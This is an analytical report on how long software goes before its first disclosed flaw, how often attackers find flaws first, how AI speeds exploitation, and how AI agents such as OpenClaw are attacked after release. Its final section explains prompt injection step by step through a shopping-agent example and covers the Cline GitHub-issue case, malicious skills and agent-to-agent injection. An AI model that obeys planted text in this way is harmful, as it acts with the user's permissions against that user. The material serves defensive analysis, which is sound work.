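If the time from a product's release to its first disclosed vulnerability is exponentially distributed with a median of 110 days, a typical product has a 2^(−30/110), or 83%, chance of going 30 days without a disclosure. A first month with no disclosures is therefore weak evidence that a product is more secure than usual.

A better product is only slightly more likely to have a silent month. With a median wait of 440 days, four times as long, the chance is 2^(−30/440), or 95%, compared with 83% for a median of 110 days. A maker who began with even odds that the product was of the better kind should, after a silent month, put the chance at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.83), or about 53%, up from 50%.

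A year without a disclosure would be much more informative. The typical product has a 10% chance of going that long without one and the better product has a 56% chance, so the estimated probability that a product is the better kind would rise to about 85%.

The calculation probably overstates even the small gain from the first month, because it assumes that people search equally effectively throughout. If Clark and colleagues are right about learning, people are less effective at the start. Attackers also gain little from attacking a new product, so a lack of known attacks may mean only that nobody has tried, and the maker might not hear of a successful attack. The flaws have an average life of 1,501 days, so 98% of them survive any given month.

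### Four attacks

Four well-known cases show how long the quiet can last and who ended it. None of the products was new when the attack came.

| Attack or flaw | Release of an affected version | Patch | Attack | Who found the flaw first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | 2000 (SQL Server 2000) | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | An outside researcher |
| MongoBleed | 5 December 2017 (MongoDB 3.6) | December 2025 | Confirmed by 29 December 2025 | The maker's staff, as far as anyone knows |
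| WannaCry | October 2009 (Windows 7) | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | A US intelligence agency |
| CVE-2026-20805 | July 2015 (Windows 10) | 13 January 2026 | Before the patch | Probably the attackers |

SQL Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. It attacked a service in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database that let several copies of the database run on one computer and directed traffic to the right one. Redmond Channel Partner's *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard* (2003) notes that this feature was new, so the worm did not affect the previous version, 7.0. The flaw in this new code became known less than two years after its release.

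David Litchfield, a researcher at Next Generation Security Software, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft (2002) released a patch in July, with a bulletin advising administrators to install it immediately. Six months later, many had not installed it, and the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had also built a version of the database engine into other products, including Visual Studio .NET and some editions of Office XP, so some owners probably didn't know they had anything to patch. Whoever wrote the worm did not need to discover the flaw, because the bulletin had already described it.

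MongoBleed also began with a new feature, a form of message compression that MongoDB introduced in version 3.6, according to AhnLab's *MongoBleed (CVE-2025-14847)*. Later versions inherited the flaw, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MongoDB security advisory (AV25-862)* (2025) lists affected releases up to 8.2.2. A customer who installed a new version in 2025 therefore received a flaw that was already several years old. Clark and colleagues describe this kind of code reuse, although as far as anyone knows, attackers did not find this flaw through long familiarity with the code.

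MongoDB found the MongoBleed flaw first, and the confirmed attacks came only after the company announced it. The Record's *US, Australia say 'MongoBleed' bug being exploited* reports that both countries' cyber agencies confirmed the attacks and that US federal agencies had until 19 January to patch. Sources differ on whether MongoDB announced the flaw on 15 or 19 December and whether exploit code appeared on 25 or 26 December.

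WannaCry was a worm too, but it encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. It spread through a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing protocol. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw, kept it secret and built an exploit, which the agency used for more than five years, according to press reports. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit, and in May the worm used it to infect more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

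Most of the machines WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched 59 days earlier. The criminals used a flaw that the National Security Agency, an attacker in the broader sense, had found and quietly used for years before the public heard of it. A study of disclosure dates like the one by Clark and colleagues would record the flaw as discovered in 2017 and count those years as part of the honeymoon.

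The last case is CVE-2026-20805, a flaw in the Desktop Window Manager, the part of Windows that draws the screen. Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026 and said that attackers were already exploiting it. The flaw let a program already running on the machine learn a memory address that Windows normally hides. Learning the address does little harm by itself, but it can make a second flaw much easier to exploit. Microsoft credited its own security staff with the discovery, so they probably noticed somebody else using the flaw. Microsoft did not say who the attackers were or how long they had known about the flaw.

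## Who finds a flaw first, and what AI has changed

Attackers probably found CVE-2026-20805 before Microsoft did, while MongoDB's own staff found MongoBleed. Four famous cases don't show which is more common, because flaws that nobody attacks rarely become famous. Larger counts put the share that attackers found first anywhere from well under 1% to about 70%, depending on which flaws they include.

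### The share of flaws that attackers use

The security firm VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws with public evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 additions in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Google's analysts had seen attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

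The figures differ sixfold partly because VulnCheck's additions include flaws published years earlier, whereas a flaw disclosed in August had only weeks to attract an attack before Google's count closed. VulnCheck's ratio is probably too low as well, because it divides attacked flaws of any age by this year's new CVEs, whose number was 45% higher than in the previous six months. Even so, there is no sign that attackers have used more than a few percent of published flaws. The claim that malicious actors find the bugs is therefore wrong as a statement about all flaws.

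A maker will worry more about the flaws that attackers do use. For these, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the time between publication of the CVE entry and the earliest evidence of exploitation:

| Earliest evidence of exploitation | Flaws added in 2025 | Flaws added in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
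| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The first row includes two flaws in each period that had no published entry. The row's share was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the rise in 2025 had reversed by the middle of 2026. Roughly one exploited flaw in four therefore fits the warning about malicious actors. A larger group had no known attack until more than a year after publication, so whoever attacked those flaws could have looked them up.

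Even the one-in-four figure is approximate. Garrity said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that a public advisory sometimes comes first, then the attacks, and only then the CVE entry. VulnCheck's dates put such a flaw in the first row, although the attackers may have learned of it from the advisory. Attacks that nobody noticed until later cause the opposite error.

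Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, found a much higher share. Of 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers exploited, 97 (70%) were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Google's later monthly averages, some of them from TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), imply about three-quarters for 2025 (8 zero-days among 10.5 exploited flaws a month) and about 60% for 2026 (11 among 18).

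Much of the gap comes from flaws first attacked more than a month after publication. Leaving them out of VulnCheck's 2026 figures would raise the share in the first row from 23% to 61%. The firms also watch different victims. Two companies that protect WordPress websites supplied the first report for 90 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. A third of the 495 were in content management systems, the software behind many ordinary websites. A bank that worries about espionage should probably plan around the higher share, and a small shop with an off-the-shelf website around the lower one.

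Ransomware groups are more likely than attackers in general to use a flaw before it is publicly known. According to VulnCheck (2026), 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware first came to light because attackers were already using them.

### Who uses zero-days

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Enterprise products accounted for 43 of the 90, or 48%, the highest share so far. About half of those 43 were in security and networking products, such as firewalls.

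The analysts could identify who was responsible for 42 of the 90 zero-days. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, were responsible for 18, state espionage groups for 15 and criminals after money for 9. It was the first year in which vendors were responsible for more than state groups were. A Google engineer told the site that most of the vendors sell mainly to nation-states, so governments and their suppliers probably account for most of the 42.

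Criminals used nearly twice as many zero-days as the five Google counted in 2024. The best-known case involved Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and other operations. Criminals were exploiting it by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch, and later sent extortion emails to executives at the companies they had stolen from.

The yearly totals don't show much of a trend. If zero-days were discovered independently, a yearly count near 90 would vary by nine or ten by chance, so a rise from 78 to 90 could easily be chance. The count probably varies more than that, because an attack on a phone may chain together three or more flaws, and Google counts each one.

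Zero-days averaged 11 a month in 2026 through August, compared with 8 in 2025, but August alone had 22, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The other seven months averaged about nine. August could be the start of a lasting rise or a single bad month.

### What the counts miss

Google counts a zero-day only after somebody detects an attack, identifies the flaw it used and makes the flaw public. Every zero-day in the 2025 total had a patch by the time Charrier and colleagues wrote. The total therefore excludes flaws that attackers were still using in secret, and the RAND records suggest some of these will stay secret for years.

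Attacks are especially hard to detect on routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a company's network, because most of them can't run the monitoring software that companies put on their computers. Google counted 14 zero-days in these devices and thinks the true number is higher. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden back door that attackers install on such equipment. These intrusions went undetected for 393 days on average. A standard policy is to keep activity logs for 90 days, so the record of how the attacker got in may be gone before anyone investigates.

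Changes in the count of detected zero-days are hard to interpret. Browsers made up less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Google's analysts credit stronger browser defences, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. A rise in the count could equally come from better detection. The count is best treated as a minimum. The measured share of exploited flaws that were zero-days is probably too low as well, because a quiet attack on a few targets is harder to notice than a mass attack through a published flaw.

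### A mean of minus seven days

Mandiant's time-to-exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation, so it is negative when attackers act first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean for 2025 at −7 days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives means of 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024, and an earlier Mandiant analysis gave 5 days for 2023.

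Kutscher takes the figure to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". The mean covers only exploited flaws and leaves out the 98% or more of published flaws with no known exploitation, so it does not imply that a typical flaw is attacked a week before its patch.

A negative mean also doesn't show that most exploited flaws are zero-days. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it. The mean is (9 × 3 − 97)/10 = −7 days, although nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. Conversely, in the 2023 figures, 70% of the exploited flaws were zero-days but the mean was still positive, so the first attacks on the other 30% must have come much later.

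Several changes could have moved the mean from 5 to −7. If the zero-days of 2023 were exploited an average of 10 days before the patch, the other flaws were exploited an average of 40 days after it, because 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 10 = 5. With the same mix of flaws, the mean falls to −7 if attackers now exploit patched flaws on the day of the patch. It also falls to about −7 if the average zero-day lead has grown to 27 days and nothing else has changed. The first change would put anyone who takes two weeks to install a patch at much greater risk, while the second might only mean that investigators have become better at tracing the earliest attacks.

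These dates are imprecise. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims and makers often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter. A six-day shift from one year to the next is smaller than that uncertainty. Imprecise dates are much less likely to explain the fall from 63 days to below zero, which is good evidence that a prompt patch now prevents fewer of the first attacks than it did in 2018.

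### How a patch reveals the flaw it fixes

Attackers can find most patched flaws by comparing the old code with the new, as they could with MongoBleed, because a patch has to change the faulty code. If an update to the voucher shop's software changed only the lines that reduce a voucher's balance, a thief would know where to look. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* compares this to a game of spot the difference. An attacker who works this way skips the hardest part of the search and only has to attack customers before they update.

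When attackers in Mandiant's 2023 sample first exploited a flaw after it was patched, they most often did so within a month of the patch, and nearly always within six months. Public exploit code was a poor predictor of attacks, as 72% of the 2023 flaws that had it had no known attack. Mandiant's analysts thought that the difficulty of exploiting a flaw and the value of the target mattered more, which fits the earlier condition that a search must be worthwhile. Attackers soon exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin, but they took much longer to exploit a complicated one in Fortinet's network security software, even though exploit code for it was public almost immediately.

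Attackers can also exploit the same flaw both before and after it is patched. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the July 2025 patch, and three more did so afterwards. Every list of exploited flaws counts it once, as a zero-day, so the lists are a poor guide to how many victims each kind of attack has. WannaCry, for example, infected all its victims after a patch was available for the flaw it used.

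### What AI has changed for attackers

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the team believed criminals had developed with AI. It let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular open-source system administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google alerted the tool's maker, which issued a patch. Google thinks finding the exploit early may have prevented its use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them.

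Google had high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The script had the tidy layout and long explanatory notes typical of AI-written code, and it included a made-up severity score. This is fairly strong evidence that AI wrote the script and weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. Google thinks AI helped find the flaw partly because of the kind of mistake involved. A developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose. A program that looks for crashes would not detect this, but a language model can compare what the code does with what it seems meant to do.

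If that is right, AI lets attackers search for flaws in a different way, as well as more cheaply. Fuzzing a product before release would then protect it less, because attackers could use a language model to look for mistakes in the program's logic that a fuzzer misses.

Patched flaws seem to have mattered more than zero-days so far. Google's count of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, and zero-days made up only 3 of the extra 7.5. The analysts suggest that attackers find it easier to have AI compare software versions and read announcements than to have it search for unknown flaws, because there is much less to read.

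In November 2026 Google reported the first system it had seen that does this without a person involved. The system, exploit_agent, compared versions of popular web applications before and after a patch, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google found it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the records suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. The configuration file contained a note describing the work as a pilot, so it was probably at an early stage.

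AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After the October 2026 patches for PHP, hundreds of them appeared online, and security staff had to check each one. Kutscher wrote in March 2026 that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and blamed most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. Evidence from later in 2026 makes that judgement look dated for patched flaws, though Google says attackers still get in in familiar ways, through stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

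### What AI has changed for makers

Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. Its analysts found that AI-discovered flaws tend to be more serious than others. Half of them let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of flaws found by other means. Only 39% were low risk, compared with 69% of the others. Almost all the rest in both groups were medium risk, with about 3% of each rated higher. Google attributes the greater seriousness of AI-discovered flaws largely to people pointing AI at important infrastructure.

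Garrity matched 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Because this is close to the overall ratio of 1.4%, he concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be attacked than others. The comparison probably understates how often AI-found flaws will be exploited, since most of them are presumably recent and 30% of newly exploited flaws in 2026 had been public for over a year. With only 14 cases, the true rate could also easily be half as high or 50% higher.

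The largest reported search comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing and warned that AI-assisted discovery could let attackers hijack systems or steal data. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, of which Garrity could trace 126 to published CVEs and one to a known attack. More than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without an update to its public ledger. Garrity thinks people have overhyped the project.

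His figures fit other explanations too. Some findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and others may be waiting for a maker to fix them. Google's analysts note that CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery and that companies often repair their own online services without requesting a CVE number. Still, 126 is a small fraction of 23,019, so AI can probably now report flaws faster than people can check and repair them.

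Anthropic limits who can use its strongest model for this kind of work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos 5.2. The argument for such a restriction is that it gives defenders a head start.

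How much a head start helps defenders depends on how many patches reach users before attackers get a comparable tool. If repair is the bottleneck, getting better at finding flaws will not help much during that time. The restriction also covers only one company's model. Google found exploit_agent connected to several models, including some that ran locally. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that underground shops sell stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text), along with models whose safeguards have been disabled. This does not show that attackers have Mythos, but they can do much of the same work without it.

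### Which side gains more

Under the assumptions of Anderson's equivalence result, a tool that makes every flaw ten times easier to find doesn't change the odds that the maker will find a flaw before an attacker does. In practice, however, makers and attackers use the tool at different times.

Before release, only the maker has the code. A maker who searches it with the best available AI model can remove many of the flaws that attackers with the same model would find later. This advantage shrinks when a better model comes out, because attackers can then use it to search code that the maker checked with the old one.

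After release, the maker has to get patches onto other people's machines, and AI does little to speed that up. Suppose half the remaining users install a patch every 14 days, which matches the median for Windows workstations. If attackers need 22 days to build an exploit, the median in the RAND records, 2^(−22/14), or 34%, of users are still exposed when the attacks begin. If attackers need four days, 82% are. Four days is realistic, since Google saw a group exploit an AI-discovered flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of disclosure, and IT-Administrator reports a probably AI-assisted campaign against hundreds of organisations four days after the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's servers.

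Garrity's data for the first half of 2026 still favoured defenders. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though makers and researchers were publishing far more flaws. He thinks that, for now, wider access to frontier models would help defenders more than attackers. But his data stop in June, before the jump in zero-days in August and the discovery of exploit_agent.

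On balance, faster discovery should help makers with new code and with services they run themselves, where they can install a patch everywhere at once. It should hurt people who run older software and update it slowly. A payment agent that runs on its maker's servers should mostly benefit, but it may depend on older outside software that is updated slowly. Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, half of them in frameworks for building and coordinating agents. It could confirm attacks on only a handful of the AI-related flaws it tracked. VulnCheck, which counts more broadly, listed 28 exploited flaws in AI products. Attackers who broke into one agent framework, Langflow, then stole login credentials.

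## How AI agents are attacked after release

An AI agent can have any flaw that ordinary software has. Its language model adds another weakness, because anyone who can get text into the model's input has some chance of changing what the agent does. Makers can patch the ordinary flaws and make the model harder to mislead, but so far nobody has made a model that planted text never misleads.

### How prompt injection works

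Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a kettle from the voucher shop for under £40.

1. The program around the model joins the maker's instructions, a list of the available tools and the shopper's request into one stretch of text, and passes it to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call that opens a product page. The program fetches the page and adds its text to the same stretch.
3. The seller has hidden a sentence in the page, claiming that the shopper also wants the order to go to a new address.
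4. The model works out what should come next, given everything it has read. The planted sentence is part of that, so it can count as a reason to act, and the model may produce a tool call that changes the address.
5. The program carries out the call with the shopper's login, since the call looks the same as one the shopper wanted.

The seller edited their own page and the login was genuine, so the attack involved no break-in. It worked because the model reads a single stream of text, in which nothing reliably separates the shopper's words from a stranger's. Developers put markers around the different parts and train models to respect them, which models usually but not always do.

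In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" explains that he named it after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a box meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. He thinks developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection, because a model that says something embarrassing harms mainly its maker. In a prompt injection, the attacker uses the user's permissions, so the user is the one at risk.

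Any text that reaches an AI agent's model may act as an instruction, even a folder name that ordinary software can safely treat as information. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes four flaws of this type in OpenClaw, a popular agent program. OpenClaw copied Slack channel details, log headers, link names and folder names into the text the model reads, so anyone who controlled one of those could insert instructions for the model.

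Permission checks offer limited protection because they happen after the model has decided what to ask for. An agent program can compare each tool call with a list of what the agent may do, but if the shopper's agent is allowed to change delivery addresses, the check will pass a change that the seller prompted.

### Three conditions for stealing data

According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three abilities:

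- It can read the user's private data.
- It reads content that an attacker may have written.
- It can send information to the outside world.

An email assistant may have all three on its own, since the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can forward messages. Even an agent that can only load web pages or images has the third ability, because it can pass on a password by including it in the address it requests.

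Users often give an agent access to private data, content from strangers and a way to send data out, without noticing that they have combined the three. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets people add tools from many sources, and one tool may read private files while another reads the web. A single tool can also provide all three. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read issues (problem reports) from strangers, open the user's private code and publish proposed changes where the strangers could see them.

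An attacker put instructions in the title of a GitHub issue for the Cline coding tool, and an AI agent that sorted new issues followed them, according to AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*. The attacker then stole the credentials Cline used to publish its software, and a malicious version went out under Cline's name.

This kind of theft fails if any of the three abilities is missing, so most makers have responded to reported attacks by closing the route through which data could leave. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and writes that the makers fixed almost all of the problems promptly. Their models would presumably still follow planted instructions if another route opened.

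The three conditions cover only data theft. An attacker can still get an agent with no private data to delete files, or get an agent that can make payments to send the attacker money without leaking any data.

### Why no single patch closes it

A programmer can permanently stop the voucher shop's two-orders trick by correcting a few lines of code, but no such lines exist for prompt injection. The model follows planted instructions for the same reason it follows useful ones, and attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Google's security team treats prompt injection as a permanent condition, not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

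One OpenClaw patch shows the limits of a software fix. OpenClaw lets agents send each other messages, and the receiving agent used to see each message as if its own user had typed it. An attacker who controlled one agent could therefore give orders to others. The patch attaches a record of where each message came from. The program can act on that record every time, and it now leaves messages from other agents out when it builds an agent's memory. The model only gets a short note that the message came from another session, which should make it less likely to obey but can't guarantee that it won't.

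Defences against prompt injection therefore lower a success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^100).

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
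|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defence lets through a tenth as many attacks, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The 5% row represents a filter that stops 95% of attacks. Willison says vendors typically claim this rate, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker facing that filter has an even chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts.

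Real attempts are not fully independent. If one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do, sending the same wording 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while sending 100 different wordings has a 63% chance. Attackers can vary the wording, and one who studies each failure before trying again will do better than the formula suggests. The expected number of successes doesn't depend on independence. If 10,000 agents read a page that misleads 1% of them, the attacker can expect to mislead about 100, and the page takes no more work to write than it would for one agent.

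Prompt injection has been public knowledge for years, so an attacker doesn't need to discover the flaw, only to find wording that works and a place where an agent will read it.

### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

OpenClaw is the best-documented case of an agent under attack. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, trace it to a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, who released it on 24 November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It connected a language model to his computer and took instructions through WhatsApp. It attracted modest attention for two months, then spread rapidly in the last week of January 2026, when its name changed twice. By 2 February, 60,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub within four days. Users can now reach it through many chat services, and it can run commands, edit files and control a web browser.

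Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories, notices that describe a flaw and its fix, published between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit and arrived at about four a day. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while developers were still applying the first patches, and the other 247 came by mid-April. Li and colleagues reported "10+" published CVEs by April, so most of these flaws probably never received a CVE number, and a study based on CVE records would miss them.

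| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, the server that connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels, the connectors to chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Checks on which commands the agent may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools for files, browsing and running commands | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container, the sealed-off space where tools can run | 39 | 8.3% |
| Add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
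| Model context, the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The first five rows hold 90% of the advisories, and all five have close equivalents in older software. In one channel flaw, OpenClaw accepted orders from a sender if either their permanent account number or their display name was on the owner's list of approved people. Anyone on the service could change their display name to match one on the list. The developers' tests passed because they checked that matching by name worked, not whether it was safe. Thirteen advisories record the same mistake in connectors for different chat services.

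For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) read 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. They found 521 instances of known software weaknesses, mostly in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution, but didn't check whether each could be exploited. About half of the 358 issues with a security label described no concrete weakness, which is a reason to be wary of raw counts.

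The pattern extends beyond one hobby project. In July 2026, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Manifold found that another browser extension could control Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by faking a user's click. Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real. This too is an ordinary flaw, but it gave an attacker access to the user's Gmail and calendar because the agent already had that access.

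The 2.3% for the model's context is a poor guide to how much prompt injection matters. Advisories describe flaws a developer can correct, so they don't count a model's general tendency to follow planted text. Prompt injection can also help attackers reach other flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three gateway flaws that together allow a complete takeover. A misled agent could connect to a server chosen by the attacker and hand over its access token. The attacker could then use the token to rewrite the list of approved commands and run anything. None of the three flaws would have been enough alone, and developers have patched them all.

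Researchers seem to have found many of the ordinary flaws before attackers used them. In late January, the security firm DepthFirst found one that let a malicious web page steal the user's token and take control of the gateway. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) notes that the patch came out shortly before the public disclosure on 3 February and that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation. VulnCheck's list of 28 exploited flaws covers all AI products. Even if all 28 had been in OpenClaw, they would be only 6% of its 470 advisories. Unnoticed attacks could raise that share, but most of the flaws probably harmed no one.

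### Add-ons that attackers published

Attackers can also create the danger themselves by publishing malicious add-ons. An OpenClaw add-on, or skill, is a folder of instructions and scripts that lets the agent do a new task, and people share skills on a public site, ClawHub. The security firm Koi Security audited 2,857 of them and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Li and colleagues report that the number of malicious skills found later reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. The number of skills examined presumably grew too, so the rise doesn't show that the malicious share increased.

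One malicious skill was advertised as a way to fetch stock prices from Yahoo Finance but did nothing with stock prices. Its instructions falsely listed a helper program that the user had to install first, and the agent passed this on in its own words. A user who trusted the agent and installed the program gave the attacker control of the computer.

No part of OpenClaw malfunctioned. The program loads a skill's instructions into the model's context with the same authority as the owner's, on the assumption that the owner chose the skill and agrees with its contents. It didn't verify that a skill was authentic or unaltered. Its checks on commands didn't apply because the user ran the helper by hand. A scan of the skill would have found no harmful code, because that code was on other websites.

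Attackers still use this approach. Ox Security, which sells software-security tools, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported its results. Among the agent skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained planted instructions or misleading tool descriptions, and none ran code on installation. Among the flagged MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, 22% contained such instructions or descriptions and 16% ran code on installation. These are shares of the flagged components, so they don't show how common bad add-ons are overall. Ox also found that 82% of the servers were malicious in the first version it saw, so a user who only watches for clean servers to turn malicious would miss most of them.

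### How many installations were exposed

OpenClaw's control panel is a web page, and many owners made theirs reachable from the public internet. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, records that a researcher found hundreds of open control panels on 25 January. Much larger counts soon followed, including one from the security firm Bitsight (Cruz, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*). Censys, a company that indexes internet-connected machines, describes its own search in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. On 9 February, SecurityScorecard released a count of more than 40,000 (SiliconANGLE, *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits*, 2026; Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*). Three days later, the count had risen to more than 135,000 (Constantinescu, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed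 online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, 2026).

Two later figures come from weaker sources, the blog longform.social and Claw Times, which reposts an interview from the news site VentureBeat.

| Count | Date | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 1,000 | 1 to 27 January | Distinct installations in Bitsight's routine scans | Cruz |
| 21,639 | 31 January | Search for the title of the control panel page | Censys |
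| Over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations in daily scans of the default port | Cruz |
| 40,214 | Published 9 February | SecurityScorecard's scans, covering 28,663 internet addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Over 135,000 | Reported 12 February | SecurityScorecard's later count | Constantinescu |
| Almost 500,000 | During the RSAC 2026 conference | One live search on Censys | Claw Times |
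| 63,070 | 31 March | Censys data, identifying the program by its responses | longform.social |

These numbers measure different things. A two-week total includes installations that owners had already deleted, and a scan of the default port misses installations on other ports. Censys's 31 January search looked only for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it may have missed the newest installations, because the project had just been renamed OpenClaw. The last two rows both rest on Censys data but differ by a factor of eight. The blog presents the 63,070 as a fall of roughly 53% from February's peak, but that peak is SecurityScorecard's number, so part of the fall may come from the change in method. The safest reading is that tens of thousands of panels were reachable in early February and that the number was rising steeply.

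Censys found that most reachable panels still required an access token, but OpenClaw accepted tokens as short as one letter, so this protection could be weak. The flaw that DepthFirst found also affected installations that outsiders couldn't reach, because the victim's own browser made the connection. The number of people at risk could therefore be higher or lower than the number of exposed panels.

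SecurityScorecard's team blames defaults that put convenience first, while Censys notes that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Cruz's account partly reconciles the two. People wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a server, changed the setting and ran into security errors. They looked for a way around each error, and one workaround was a single configuration option. Steinberger himself had warned that "most non-techies should not install this."

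### Did release or attention start the clock?

The first of the 470 advisories came 68 days after Clawdbot's release. This isn't surprising, since the median honeymoon period, the time from release to the first disclosed vulnerability, is 110 days for operating systems and other popular software. If waiting times are exponential with that median, 35% of products would have a disclosure within 68 days. The many advisories that followed are harder to explain by the release date.

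A generous assumption is that all 470 flaws were in the code from the start and that people found them at the pace typical of open-source projects, where a flaw lasts 1,501 days on average. At that pace, people would have found about 470 × (1 − e^(−68/1501)) = 21 flaws in the first 68 days, the first of them after two or three days. Instead, no flaws were recorded until 31 January, and then 73 were recorded in 17 days, so hardly anyone can have been looking for them in December.

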